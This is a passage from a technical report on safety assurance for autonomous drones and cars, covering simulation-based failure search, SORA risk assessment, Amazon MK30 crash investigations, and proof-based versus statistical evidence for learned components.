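Engineers often test a drone's obstacle avoidance software the way they test pedestrian braking in cars, by searching in simulation for situations where it fails. Regulators, who decide where the drone may fly, care more about how often it will crash and how many people will be underneath. They rely on probability and flight hours.

### Searching for obstacles that defeat a drone

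The 2016 drone paper in the review by Borg and colleagues, by Zou and colleagues, searched for dangerous encounters with other aircraft. Later tools place stationary obstacles in the drone's path instead. One of them, Surrealist, comes from Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. They were concerned that simulated tests may not resemble what drones meet in the field, so Surrealist starts from the logs of real flights. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes its two phases:

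1. In replication, Surrealist places boxes in a simulator and adjusts them until the simulated flight resembles the real one.
2. In generation, it changes the boxes step by step and keeps the changes that make the flight more dangerous.

The first phase matches the simulator to one real flight. The harder variants differ from that flight, so any danger found in them is only a prediction until someone flies them for real.

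The same test can also produce different flights, so *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) ran each Surrealist test nine times, which produced about 5,000 flight logs. If a layout leads to a close pass in half of all runs, the chance of seeing none in nine runs is 1 in 512. If it leads to one in a tenth of runs, that chance is 39%.

Since 2024, researchers have compared such tools in yearly competitions. Each tool gets a flight route and must place boxes, without overlaps, in an area of 70 by 40 metres so that the drone flies dangerously close to one, defined as within 1.5 metres. The software under test is PX4-Avoidance, an open-source system that uses cameras to avoid obstacles. The organisers also score variety, since a tool could otherwise submit many near-copies of one layout. All the scored flights take place in simulation, so the rankings don't show how many of the close passes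 would happen outdoors.

One simulated flight can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). That entry saved time by screening layouts with a simpler simulator, about ten times as fast. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced the simpler simulator with a small neural network that predicts how close the drone will come. Each layout has two boxes, and five numbers describe each box: its width, height, rotation and two coordinates. The search then works as follows:

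1. Rotate and shift the route so that its most useful straight segment matches the one the network trained on.
2. Generate random layouts, predict the smallest distance for each, and keep the layouts with the lowest predictions. Repeat this 100 times.
3. For another 100 rounds, swap in new layouts that add variety, as long as their predicted distance is below 1.5 metres.
4. Run the final set in the full simulator to check the predictions.

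On average, 42% of the layouts chosen this way were dangerous, compared with about 10% of random ones. Running 100 five-minute simulations, which takes about eight hours of computing, would therefore produce 42 dangerous flights instead of 10. The network first needed data from 2,716 simulated flights, about 270 of which would also have been dangerous at the random rate. Its predictions carried over poorly to some routes, because a drone that has just come out of a turn may react differently from one flying straight.

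### Where the learned component sits

The neural network in that study is part of the testing tool. PX4-Avoidance plans with a conventional algorithm that scores possible directions by how close they would bring the drone to obstacles. The competitions therefore provide good evidence about search methods but little about learned avoidance. The same tools could test a learned controller, because they need only its flight path, and *Bridging Research and Practice* has already adapted Surrealist to a four-legged robot.

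*Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) tested a learned system in real flights. The drone avoided a single stationary obstacle every time. With four obstacles, it collided once because one of them was in a gap in the sensors' coverage, so the network had no data it could have used to avoid it. A search could find this failure only if the simulator reproduces the sensors' blind spots.

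### One delivery flight through SORA

A regulator can't learn from a search for failures how often the drone will crash in ordinary use. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, addresses this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), and published version 2.5 in 2024. European authorities use SORA for flights that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but don't need certification like an airliner's.

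Take a delivery drone up to 3 metres across that flies at up to 35 metres per second over a suburb with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre. It stays below 500 feet, in airspace without air traffic control. In outline, the operator goes through these steps:

1. **Ground risk.** A table combines the drone's size and speed with the population and gives class 6. Each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one below.
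2. **Ground mitigations.** Most people are indoors, which takes off one class. A parachute that makes an impact much less harmful takes off another, if test evidence supports it. This leaves class 4.
3. **Air risk.** The scale runs from a to d, and low flight over a built-up area starts at c. The operator can argue for b by showing that few aircraft fly there.
4. **Avoiding other aircraft.** At class c, the means of avoiding aircraft must cut the remaining collision risk to a third or less. The limit is two-thirds at b and one-tenth at d.
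5. **Assurance level.** Ground class 4 and air class c together give level IV, on a scale from I to VI.
6. **Containment.** The operator shows that the drone won't stray into neighbouring areas, with stricter requirements if more people live there.
7. **Evidence.** The assurance level determines how robust the evidence must be for each of a list of safety objectives, such as reliable design, maintenance and crew training. For low robustness, a declaration is usually enough. Medium requires supporting evidence, such as test results, and high requires an independent check. At level IV, reliable design needs medium robustness.

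The parachute doesn't lower the assurance level in this example. Without it, the ground risk would be class 5, and the level would still be IV. The parachute lowers the level only if the operator also reduces the air risk to class b. The level is then III with the parachute and IV without it.

Level III corresponds to at most one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, and level IV to one per 10,000. By the 3/*n* bound, demonstrating these rates by flight testing alone would take 3,000 and 30,000 hours, respectively, without a loss of control.

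SORA has no separate requirements for machine learning, so a learned component has to meet the same objectives as any other part. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images would come under step 4, which sets a surprisingly low statistical requirement. If the system prevented a near collision in all of eight independent test encounters that would otherwise have ended in one, this would show with 95% confidence that it fails in less than a third of such encounters, because 0.67⁸ is about 0.04. A full estimate also has to count the collisions that the system causes, which requires encounter models like those for ACAS Xu.

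The requirement can be light because restrictions on where and how the drone flies already remove much of the risk. At SORA levels V and VI, critical software should also follow recognised development standards, which again raises the difficulty of tracing requirements to a trained network.

### Flight hours and the people below

One FAA route to certification, durability and reliability testing, relies even more directly on flying. The manufacturer must fly the drone for a set number of hours without a failure that makes it crash, go out of control, leave its permitted area or land outside its planned recovery area. Drones that will fly over more people need more hours.

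A simple calculation shows why. Let *λ* be the number of crashes per hour, *ρ* the number of people per square metre and *A* the area that a falling drone hits. The drone then hits *λ* · *ρ* · *A* people per hour on average. If that must stay below a limit *T*, the crash rate can be at most *T*/(*ρ* · *A*), and the 3/*n* bound gives

*n* = 3 · *ρ* · *A* / *T*.

Suppose *A* is 10 square metres and *T* is one person per million hours. To fly where there are 100 people per square kilometre, the drone needs 3,000 hours without a crash, which corresponds to the failure rate of SORA's level III. Where there are 5,000 people per square kilometre, it needs 150,000 hours. If buildings and a parachute each reduce the harm by a factor of ten, the 150,000 hours fall to 1,500, so these measures can replace much of the testing. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the FAA.

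Flight hours count as evidence of safety only if the flights are independent, the drone stays the same and the conditions match real use. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has had accidents that put all three in doubt.

### Two drones that thought they had landed

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. As each came in to land, its software wrongly registered that the drone was on the ground and shut off the motors, at 217 feet in one case and 183 feet in the other. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the probable cause as an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

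Reports disagree about the weather. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports, citing NTSB documents, that the update made the drones' lidar, a laser sensor, more prone to error in rain. But the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

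Either way, the update changed the system, so hours flown with the old software were weak evidence about the new one. The two crashes were also not independent. A manufacturer can collect flight hours quickly by flying many drones at once, but if they all run the same software in the same conditions, one fault can crash them all.

Amazon's removal of two landing switches from the MK30 may also have contributed to the crashes. The switches were on the underside of the previous model, the MK27, and closed when the drone touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the MK27's software needed two of three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, to agree that the drone had landed. If each switch had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being stuck closed, about one in 500 wrong lidar readings would have shut off the motors. Amazon says it is misleading to suggest that the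 switches would have prevented the crashes, and that it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident.

Any function that can shut off a drone's motors needs this kind of protection, even if engineers added it for safety. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a drone that crashed near a hospital in Coventry on its sixth flight in a row. The drone had a second pilot as a safeguard, whose controller was still set to "disarm" at takeoff. When the drone came within range of that controller, a software bug let this setting cut power to the motors.

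### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes NTSB records, gives the sequence of events. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone left the delivery centre at 9:47, and its data stopped less than two minutes later, when it was about 200 feet up and 150 feet from the crane. The morning was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility.

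The second drone hit the crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports. If it flew the same route as the first drone, it set off about seven minutes after that drone's data stopped. A rule that grounds the fleet when a drone disappears without explanation might have prevented the second collision.

The route's safety depended on people noticing new obstacles, and Amazon's crews normally looked only twice a day, in the morning and around midday. With scans at 7:00 and 12:00, a crane put up at a random time between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would reduce the average delay to 30 minutes.

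FLYING describes the MK30 as designed to make a "safe contingent landing" when it meets an unexpected obstacle, yet both drones hit a stationary crane in good weather. The NTSB's factual report gives no cause. Amazon says in CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that there was no problem with the drones or their technology, although it has added inspections for cranes. That could be true if it means only that every part worked as designed. In that case, the operation had left its ODD without anyone noticing, because the approved procedure assumed that a route clear at 7:00 would still be clear at 9:47.

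A search like the one in the drone competitions would probably not have found this danger. Its obstacles are boxes, while the crane had a lattice boom raised at about 25 degrees. The search also tests only the avoidance software, not the schedule of the people on the roof.

The published findings do not connect the Pendleton or Tolleson accidents to a trained network, so assuring only the learned component would not have addressed the causes of either.

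### Amazon's operating record

Amazon says its drones fly nearly 6,000 times a day and have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. In 2023 its total deliveries had only just passed 100. If an average flight lasts ten minutes, which is plausible for a drone that cruises at 67 miles per hour and delivers within 7.5 miles, the fleet flies about 1,000 hours a day. At that rate, it flies the 3,000 hours from the earlier example every three days.

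The drones have still crashed. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* reports that one hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026 and fell to the ground. Later that year, another dropped off a package in Huntington Woods, Michigan, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. Amazon reported no injuries in either case.

An MK30 had hit an overhead cable in a similar way in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* quotes Amazon as saying, "This was not a crash", because the drone then made a controlled descent. In Michigan, the drone went out of control after the same kind of contact.

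Cables are hard for cameras to detect. In the image from a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, a cable 1 centimetre thick is only about one pixel wide from 10 metres away. Amazon also tests the contingent landing with deliberate obstructions. In February 2025, an MK30 crashed during one such test, for which staff had put a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone overhead, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025).

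Two crashes in fewer than a million deliveries would be a rate of more than two per million. We can't calculate an upper limit, because the press reports may not cover every crash and Amazon gives its delivery totals only in round numbers. A public record like Waymo's would let regulators compare actual crash rates with the rates they assumed when they approved the flights. Amazon isn't the largest operator. FLYING reported in November 2025 that two competitors, Zipline and Wing, had together made more than 2 million deliveries worldwide.

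### Part 108

The FAA currently approves many flights beyond the operator's sight case by case. The MK30s in Tolleson, for example, were flying under an exemption. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace much of this case-by-case process. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains that operators would need a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and a certificate for larger or riskier ones, which would get a more thorough review. Package delivery could require either, depending on its scale.

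The most disputed part of the proposal is right of way. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the first-round comments were about right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

The choice affects how much evidence a learned component would need. If crewed aircraft broadcast their position, a drone can avoid them using a radio receiver and conventional software. If they don't, and the drone has to give way, it needs to detect them itself, perhaps with a camera and a neural network. Developers would then have to show how often the network misses a small aircraft against a bright sky or a cluttered background. Cranes and cables don't broadcast anything, so the right-of-way rule would not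 have helped in Tolleson or Huntington Woods.

The FAA reopened comments on these issues until 11 February 2026. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the transport department's chief of staff attributes the delay partly to not wanting to tie the rule to one technology. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July. The law requires it to issue the rule by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

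## Why the domains prefer different methods

The eight learned systems described so far differ in what the network does and in how much engineers can write down about its task.

| System | Learned component | Input | Physical model | Written specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 controller | Control | 6–10 numbers per network | Yes, but wrong after damage | Yes: follow the reference model |
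| ACAS Xu networks | Decision | 5 numbers | Yes | Yes: advice for given positions and speeds |
| TaxiNet | Perception | 216,000 numbers | Of the aircraft, not the pictures | Only for position and heading |
| SMIRK pedestrian brake | Perception | Camera picture | Of the car, not the pictures | No, only labelled examples |
| Waymo taxi | Several stages | Data from many sensors | Of the car, not other road users | In part, such as traffic rules |
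| Robot arm with a learned policy | Perception to movement | Camera pictures and joint angles | Of the arm, with a speed limit for people | For distance and energy, not the task |
| Caltech drones and Swift | Control | 31 numbers for Swift's policy | Yes, except for some air forces | Yes: a path or a series of gates |
| Delivery drone | Obstacle detection, if learned | Camera and laser data | Of the drone, not its surroundings | Yes: a minimum distance |

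They also differ in how people use and approve them.

| System | Fallback | Use so far | Who approves | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 controller | Conventional controls and pilot | One research aircraft | NASA, for test flights | Simulated failures, stability proof, flight tests |
| ACAS Xu networks | None | Simulation | Nobody | Formal proof, simulated encounters |
| TaxiNet | Stop | Experiments | Nobody yet | Error statistics; for a smaller network, a proof over generated pictures |
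| SMIRK pedestrian brake | Driver | Simulation | Nobody | Test cases, safety case |
| Waymo taxi | Slow down or pull over | 271 million miles | No federal approval; permits in California | Scenario tests, crash statistics |
| Robot arm with a learned policy | Brake and hold still | Laboratory trials | Manufacturer or independent body | Proof of the shield, small trials |
| Caltech drones and Swift | Conventional controller for the Caltech drones | Short flights | Nobody | Tracking proof for the Caltech drones, races for Swift |
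| Delivery drone | Hover or land | Thousands of flights a day | FAA or European authorities | Flight hours, limits on where it flies, searches for failures |

Seven factors might explain why the evidence differs: where the component sits in the system, whether there is a usable physical model, whether people can write a specification, whether there is a safe fallback, how much the system is used, which authority approves it, and the history of research in each field. Eight examples can show that an explanation has exceptions, but not how common each method is across an industry.

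### Perception or control

The choice of method depends most on where the learned component sits in the system. The F-15's controller and TaxiNet both steer aircraft, so their domain can't explain why their evidence differs. The controller works with a few physical quantities, which suit a Lyapunov proof better than the pixels TaxiNet works with. Swift is an exception, because its policy is a small controller but the evidence for it is mostly a record of races.

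A physical model helps only if it covers what the network does. In Neural-Lander, the network estimates only the force of the air and equations of motion cover the rest, which made the tracking proof possible. SMIRK's developers had equally simple equations for a braking car, but those equations don't determine which pixels show a pedestrian.

A written specification can also help make formal proof possible, as it did for the ACAS Xu networks. At the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues describe, experts reported successful formal verification of decision-making and path planning, where the inputs are also physical quantities. But a clear specification doesn't always lead to a proof. The drone competitions define danger precisely and test conventional software, yet researchers still search for failures in simulation.

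Comparing similar tasks across domains is fairer. A car that keeps to its lane by camera has almost the same task as TaxiNet. Both systems estimate a sideways distance and an angle from a picture, both have simple equations of motion, and neither has a formal definition of the pictures it might receive. Researchers could train a picture generator on motorway scenes and repeat the proof for a car.

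A car has much less room for error than a taxiing aircraft. If an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second points 2 degrees away from its line, it drifts sideways at 0.17 metres per second and takes 46 seconds to reach TaxiNet's 8-metre limit. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At 30 metres per second and the same angle, it drifts at about 1 metre per second and leaves the lane in 0.8 seconds. The same kind of proof for a car would therefore need smaller cells and shorter time steps, and a monitor that waits for ten rejected pictures might react too late.

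SMIRK brakes for pedestrians and ACAS Xu avoids other aircraft. The tasks are similar, but the safety evidence is very different because the systems receive different inputs. ACAS Xu receives the intruder's position and speed from other equipment, while SMIRK has to recognise a person in a picture. With a reliable list of pedestrians and their positions, SMIRK would need only a short braking rule, which engineers could prove correct. Developers of a drone that had to find other aircraft with a camera would face the same recognition problem.

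The choice between proof and testing seems to depend mainly on whether the learned component handles perception or control, and less on the domain itself. Testing appears to suit cars because their learned components often interpret images, while flight control appears suited to proof because its inputs are speeds and angles. The domain still affects how much error is tolerable, what the fallback can do and who has to approve the system.

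### A proved rule for cars

If this is right, engineers should be able to use proof in cars wherever the inputs are physical quantities. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is an example. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, starting with "do not hit someone from behind".

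The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as its designers guarantee. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v* · *t* + ½*a* · *t*² + (*v* + *a* · *t*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

where *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* is its guaranteed braking and *B* is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

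Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and another 55.1 metres while stopping, and the front car stops after 25 metres.

The proof applies the same argument to each dangerous moment in turn. A car that starts with a safe gap drives normally until the gap becomes too small. It must then brake after the response time, and the formula guarantees that it will stop or regain a safe gap without hitting the car in front. When several cars are nearby, the planner calculates a limit for each one and follows the strictest.

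The guarantee depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car brakes harder than *B*, the rear car may hit it. Setting *B* extremely high would remove this risk, but it would mean assuming that every moving car could stop instantly, which raises the gap in the example to about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

The proof also assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher *b* for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than human drivers, but the formula can fail if *b* exceeds *B*. With *b* = 8 and *B* = 6, the formula gives a gap of 4.5 metres. The rear car closes in by 5 metres before its speed matches the front car's, so they collide while both are still moving.

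RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision, and that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules. It does not promise that the car will never be in an accident, because a car with traffic on all sides can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the approach as a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check, rather than a method of driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the RSS rules.

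### Why the proof stops at perception

RSS covers planning, which starts from distances and speeds, but not the sensors that measure them. If the camera places the front car 45 metres away when it is really 35, the planner calculates that the gap is safe and keeps going. The proof is still correct, but only for the measured distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use data to validate sensing. They aim for a rate of one death per billion hours of driving and propose to support this with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. They need so few hours because they rely on independent sensor systems. If two systems each fail in one hour out of 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* bound, showing the rate for a single system takes about 96,000 hours.

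As with BMW's sensors, the result depends on the two systems failing independently, which is hard to check. Suppose fog blinds both systems in one hour per million. The combined failure rate would then be 1,000 times the target, but 100,000 hours of data would have only about a 10% chance of including such an hour.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) discusses an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version, just as a person in fog is hard for every camera to detect.

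### A safe way to stop

A robot arm can brake and hold still, so engineers can prove that its shield works and leave the learned policy unverified. The experts at the seminar thought conventional safety functions could reduce the risk from AI in controlled places such as factories, but doubted that these functions would adapt easily to more open surroundings. The National Academies draw a similar contrast between industrial robots, whose surroundings are reasonably predictable, and self-driving cars.

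TaxiNet shows that a safe stop doesn't always make the network's own errors less important, because its monitor still accepts many wrong estimates.

According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the experts saw protecting a network with conventional components as a way to gain confidence in all domains, particularly aviation. They warned that this gives up much of the benefit of a network that can handle new situations.

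### How much testing rare failures need

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is not excessive. Even if a critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

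As with the cart, showing this rate by testing alone takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for that failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

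Repairing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the common faults first and the remaining ones appear more and more rarely. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from six real programs until the predicted failure rate was low enough. Finding just the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Crash statistics matter so much for Waymo partly because a large taxi fleet can drive enough to collect useful evidence about serious crashes. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers takes 275 million miles, or 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. The aviation target requires about 270 times as many hours, so an airline fleet can't collect enough evidence about catastrophic failures.

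But this difference depends on the safety target as well as the vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that society will expect self-driving cars to be about 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and they base their target of one death per billion hours partly on aviation standards. Testing that target over 3 billion hours of driving would mean covering 90 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, which would take 450 years at Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year.

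SMIRK doesn't fit the explanation, because it has never driven on a real road and its evidence still consists mostly of tests.

### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/*n* bound takes no account of what engineers know before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, a statement of how likely different failure rates seem before testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative version in which engineers state only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

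Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car meets a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers. They want 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of belief falls on a rate just above the human one, because a car with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from one that is safe enough.

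The starting odds in favour of the car are 90 to 10, or 9. The odds needed for 95% confidence are 95 to 5, or 19. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and the number of miles needed is

*n* = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that the simple bound requires. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the prior odds are 1/9 and the same formula gives 476 million miles. Prior knowledge therefore reduces the testing required only if it is strongly favourable.

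The method doesn't reduce testing enough to make the aviation target practical. Engineers who start with 90% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour would still need about 755 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident of 10⁻⁹, which would take one aircraft about 86,000 years of flying. With a realistic amount of testing, nearly all the final confidence has to come from the prior.

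Littlewood and Strigini had already asked where such a prior could come from. If a development method has succeeded in all *k* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Eight successes would give the 90% in the example. However, engineers would have to know that all eight earlier cars met the goal, and by the 3/*n* bound, showing this for one car would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

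Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify this subsystem with conventional methods, and a proof of its safety then provides the initial confidence for the statistical analysis of road tests. This approach is more convincing for a robot arm than for a car, because a car needs perception to know when to stop.

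Engineers can use the same approach to carry evidence from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it must drive about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the engineers have no direct belief that the new version meets the goal.

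Companies can also expand a service in stages, so early evidence comes from a small fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage to a cautious prediction of failure-free driving over a limited period. The experts at the seminar had seen companies use a similar approach and disagreed about its ethics. Some objected to removing the safety driver while the company was still gathering evidence, because this tests the car on the public.

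### Who approves the system

The evidence can differ with the approving authority even when the technology is the same. Pai could derive an error rate for an aircraft's camera system from aviation rules, but SMIRK's developers had no limit for the whole car from which to derive one.

Four of the eight systems are research projects, so they have no approving authority. Nobody required a proof for the ACAS Xu networks, for instance. The approving authority therefore explains the choice of method better for products than for published research.

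The EU AI Act treats similar technology differently depending on the product that uses it. Under the text adopted in 2024, a learned safety component in a robot that needs independent assessment must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data quality and human oversight. For cars and aircraft, including drones, these requirements apply only indirectly. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under vehicle and aviation law. The same network for detecting people could therefore come directly under the Act in a factory robot but under vehicle law in a car. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, so robot makers can't rely on the 2024 text alone to determine their duties.

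### Research habits and borrowed methods

Researchers also tend to use the examples and tools their colleagues already have, such as ACAS Xu, a popular example in formal verification. The F-15 project is an exception, because its engineers relied heavily on simulated failures even though their field has a long tradition of control theory.

Habit may explain some of the differences, since several methods have worked after researchers moved them to another domain. For example, conservative Bayesian methods were used for nuclear protection systems before Zhao and colleagues extended them to cars. They had to change the mathematics to allow for a few failures, because cars occasionally crash, whereas nuclear protection systems must get through testing without any failures.

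Search-based testing has moved from aircraft to cars. Researchers first used adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulation for likely paths to failure, on aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) applies it to cars and uses the RSS rules in the search. This combines two families of methods, testing and mathematical rules.

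Some methods also come from quality control in manufacturing. Chen and colleagues took the six headings of their driving safety case from a model that factories use to trace the causes of defects.

Run-time assurance is used in more of these domains than any other method. The F-15's floating limiter, TaxiNet's monitor, the robot arm's shield, the drone's Simplex architecture and the car's safety cage all restrict a network with a component outside it. Engineers can reuse this design, but they have to identify a new safe action and gather new evidence for each machine.

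Troubitsyna and colleagues report that experts want industries to learn from each other but don't expect this to be easy. Even the safety case, which several industries use, has no standard structure. Some researchers treat it as a model that a computer can evaluate, while others see it mainly as a way for people to explain their reasoning to each other.
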